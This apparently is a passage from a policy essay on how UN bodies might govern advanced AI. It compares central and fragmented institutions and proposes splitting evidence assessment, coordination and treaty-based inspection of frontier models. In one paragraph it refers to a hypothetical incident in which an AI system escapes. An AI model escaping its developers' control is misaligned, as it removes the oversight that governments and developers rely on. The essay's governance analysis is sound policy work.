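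Their case for central power draws partly on an environmental mistake. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. These gases strongly warm the climate, but no central body had the authority to resolve the conflict between protecting the ozone layer and limiting warming, and governments agreed to phase them down only decades later. The same could happen in AI governance if one organisation helped countries obtain powerful open models while another tried to contain them. Small foreign ministries also struggle to follow all the UN's existing meetings on AI, which supports the argument about efficiency.

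The evidence on slowness is less clear. ODET is a central coordinating office and opened quickly. Governments took longer when they had to transfer authority or money, whether the resulting body was central or one of many. Cihon and colleagues' warning about brittleness has more support, as the American exit from UNIDO showed. With AI work spread across the UN, the United States can leave UNESCO and still sit on the ITU's Council. If one agency handled all the UN's AI work, leaving it would end American participation in all of that work.

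The IAEA is a partial exception to the trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. Governments achieved both by exempting the strongest nuclear powers from the rules, an approach that would not work for AGI.

Cihon and colleagues observed that the United States has led most successful moves from one forum to another. Its preference for a bilateral channel over UN supervision fits that pattern, though China now also works through several forums at once. Changing forums is not always harmful. When talks on landmines stalled, supporters of a ban negotiated a treaty elsewhere. Supporters of an AGI treaty might have to do the same if the Assembly could not agree.

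Cihon and colleagues held off recommending a central body and suggested watching three things: whether institutions' rules conflict, whether the institutions coordinate, and whether they fill gaps on their own initiative. There is little direct conflict so far, mainly because few of the rules are binding. The institutions coordinate reasonably well, with ITU and UNESCO staff helping to run the Scientific Panel's secretariat. They have done badly at filling gaps. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues wrote that international law did not clearly cover machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It still doesn't, and no UN body has the job of receiving incident reports or testing frontier models. By their criteria, the case for a central body is now stronger, at least for those two tasks.

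Others have largely accepted that several bodies will share the work. Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that many people expected overlapping institutions for different uses of AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations published *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal*. But dividing the work this way can still leave important parts of it undone.

### Should the tasks come before the form?

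Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, argues that founders should first decide what an institution is for. She distinguishes four roles: coordinating, analysing, developing and investigating. Early choices matter because institutions are hard to change once they exist, and governments tend to use whatever is available in a crisis. The present UN bodies fill the first two roles fairly well, with ODET coordinating and the Scientific Panel analysing, but none of them investigates.

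The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report started from the same principle, that "form follows function". Global Partners Digital (2024), a human rights organisation, complained that the final report abandoned it. The complaint is partly fair, because the Advisory Body chose an office partly on the basis of what was feasible within a year. But the final report did list tasks for the office and for a possible future agency.

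UNIDO's founding members disagreed about its purpose, which shows the risk of choosing a body's form before agreeing on what it is for. But a body's emphasis can also change after it opens. The IAEA's shifted from supplying nuclear material to inspecting it, which was possible because its statute already provided for some inspectors. Founders therefore need to consider the tasks a body may need to take on later, as well as those governments will accept now.

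Negotiators cannot always settle the body's tasks separately from its placement, because whether governments accept a task depends partly on who controls it. The United States might accept model testing by a body on which it had a guaranteed seat, but not by an organ of the Assembly. Negotiators have some choice about where to place the lighter tasks, but much less about where to place compulsory inspection.

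### Dividing the work between three bodies

These limits suggest a mixed arrangement. The Scientific Panel would continue to assess evidence under the Assembly, ODET would coordinate from the Secretariat, and a new treaty body would carry out inspections. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) also favours several institutions centred on the UN, with a mechanism to coordinate them. Staff of several Chinese technology companies contributed to the paper, whose authors include researchers from China and Britain.

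Each body would do work that its legal form allows. Keeping the Panel and the inspectors apart would also make it harder for governments angry about an inspection to retaliate by cutting the Panel's budget. If the treaty took ten years, the other two bodies could keep working.

Merging all three would save little money. ODET's yearly regular budget is less than half a per cent of the IAEA's, so almost all the cost of a mixed arrangement would come from the inspectorate. A shortage of specialists is a bigger problem because, as Cihon and colleagues point out, fragmented organisations each have to find their own machine-learning experts. The Panel and the inspectorate could share some technical staff, as long as they did not review their own inspections.

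The most serious drawback is delay when responsibility passes from one body to another. In the invented incident, ODET might wait for the Panel to say whether the escape was serious, while the Panel waited for the inspectors' evidence and the inspectors waited for ODET to forward A's report. The founders could avoid this with one definition of an incident, one duty officer and a fixed deadline for passing on reports. Inspectors should be able to start without the Panel's approval. The inspectors would also need rules on which company secrets they could share with the Panel. Otherwise, the Panel's public assessment might be no better informed than it is now.

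Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, which discusses a leaked draft of the Advisory Body's final report, objects to making the Secretariat a superstructure above work already under way elsewhere. The small office that states created is far from a superstructure. It may well be too weak to make other bodies meet a deadline, so the duty to respond should be in the treaty and in the Panel's mandate.

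The mix could also leave out the most dangerous systems. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that overlapping institutions suit commercial AI but do not reach strategic development, which takes place inside rival blocs. If the treaty left out military uses, as the Panel's mandate does, a government could move a project to its defence ministry and so outside the remit of both bodies. Commercial and strategic AI are harder to separate than the paper suggests, because general-purpose models serve both purposes. Inspectors would therefore have reason to examine large training runs whatever their stated purpose, but governments would resist because the same models have strategic uses.

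If country A stayed out of the treaty, B and C could inspect only the computers on their own territory. ODET could still call A, and the Panel could still write about what had happened there, but neither could require A's developer to hand over its logs.
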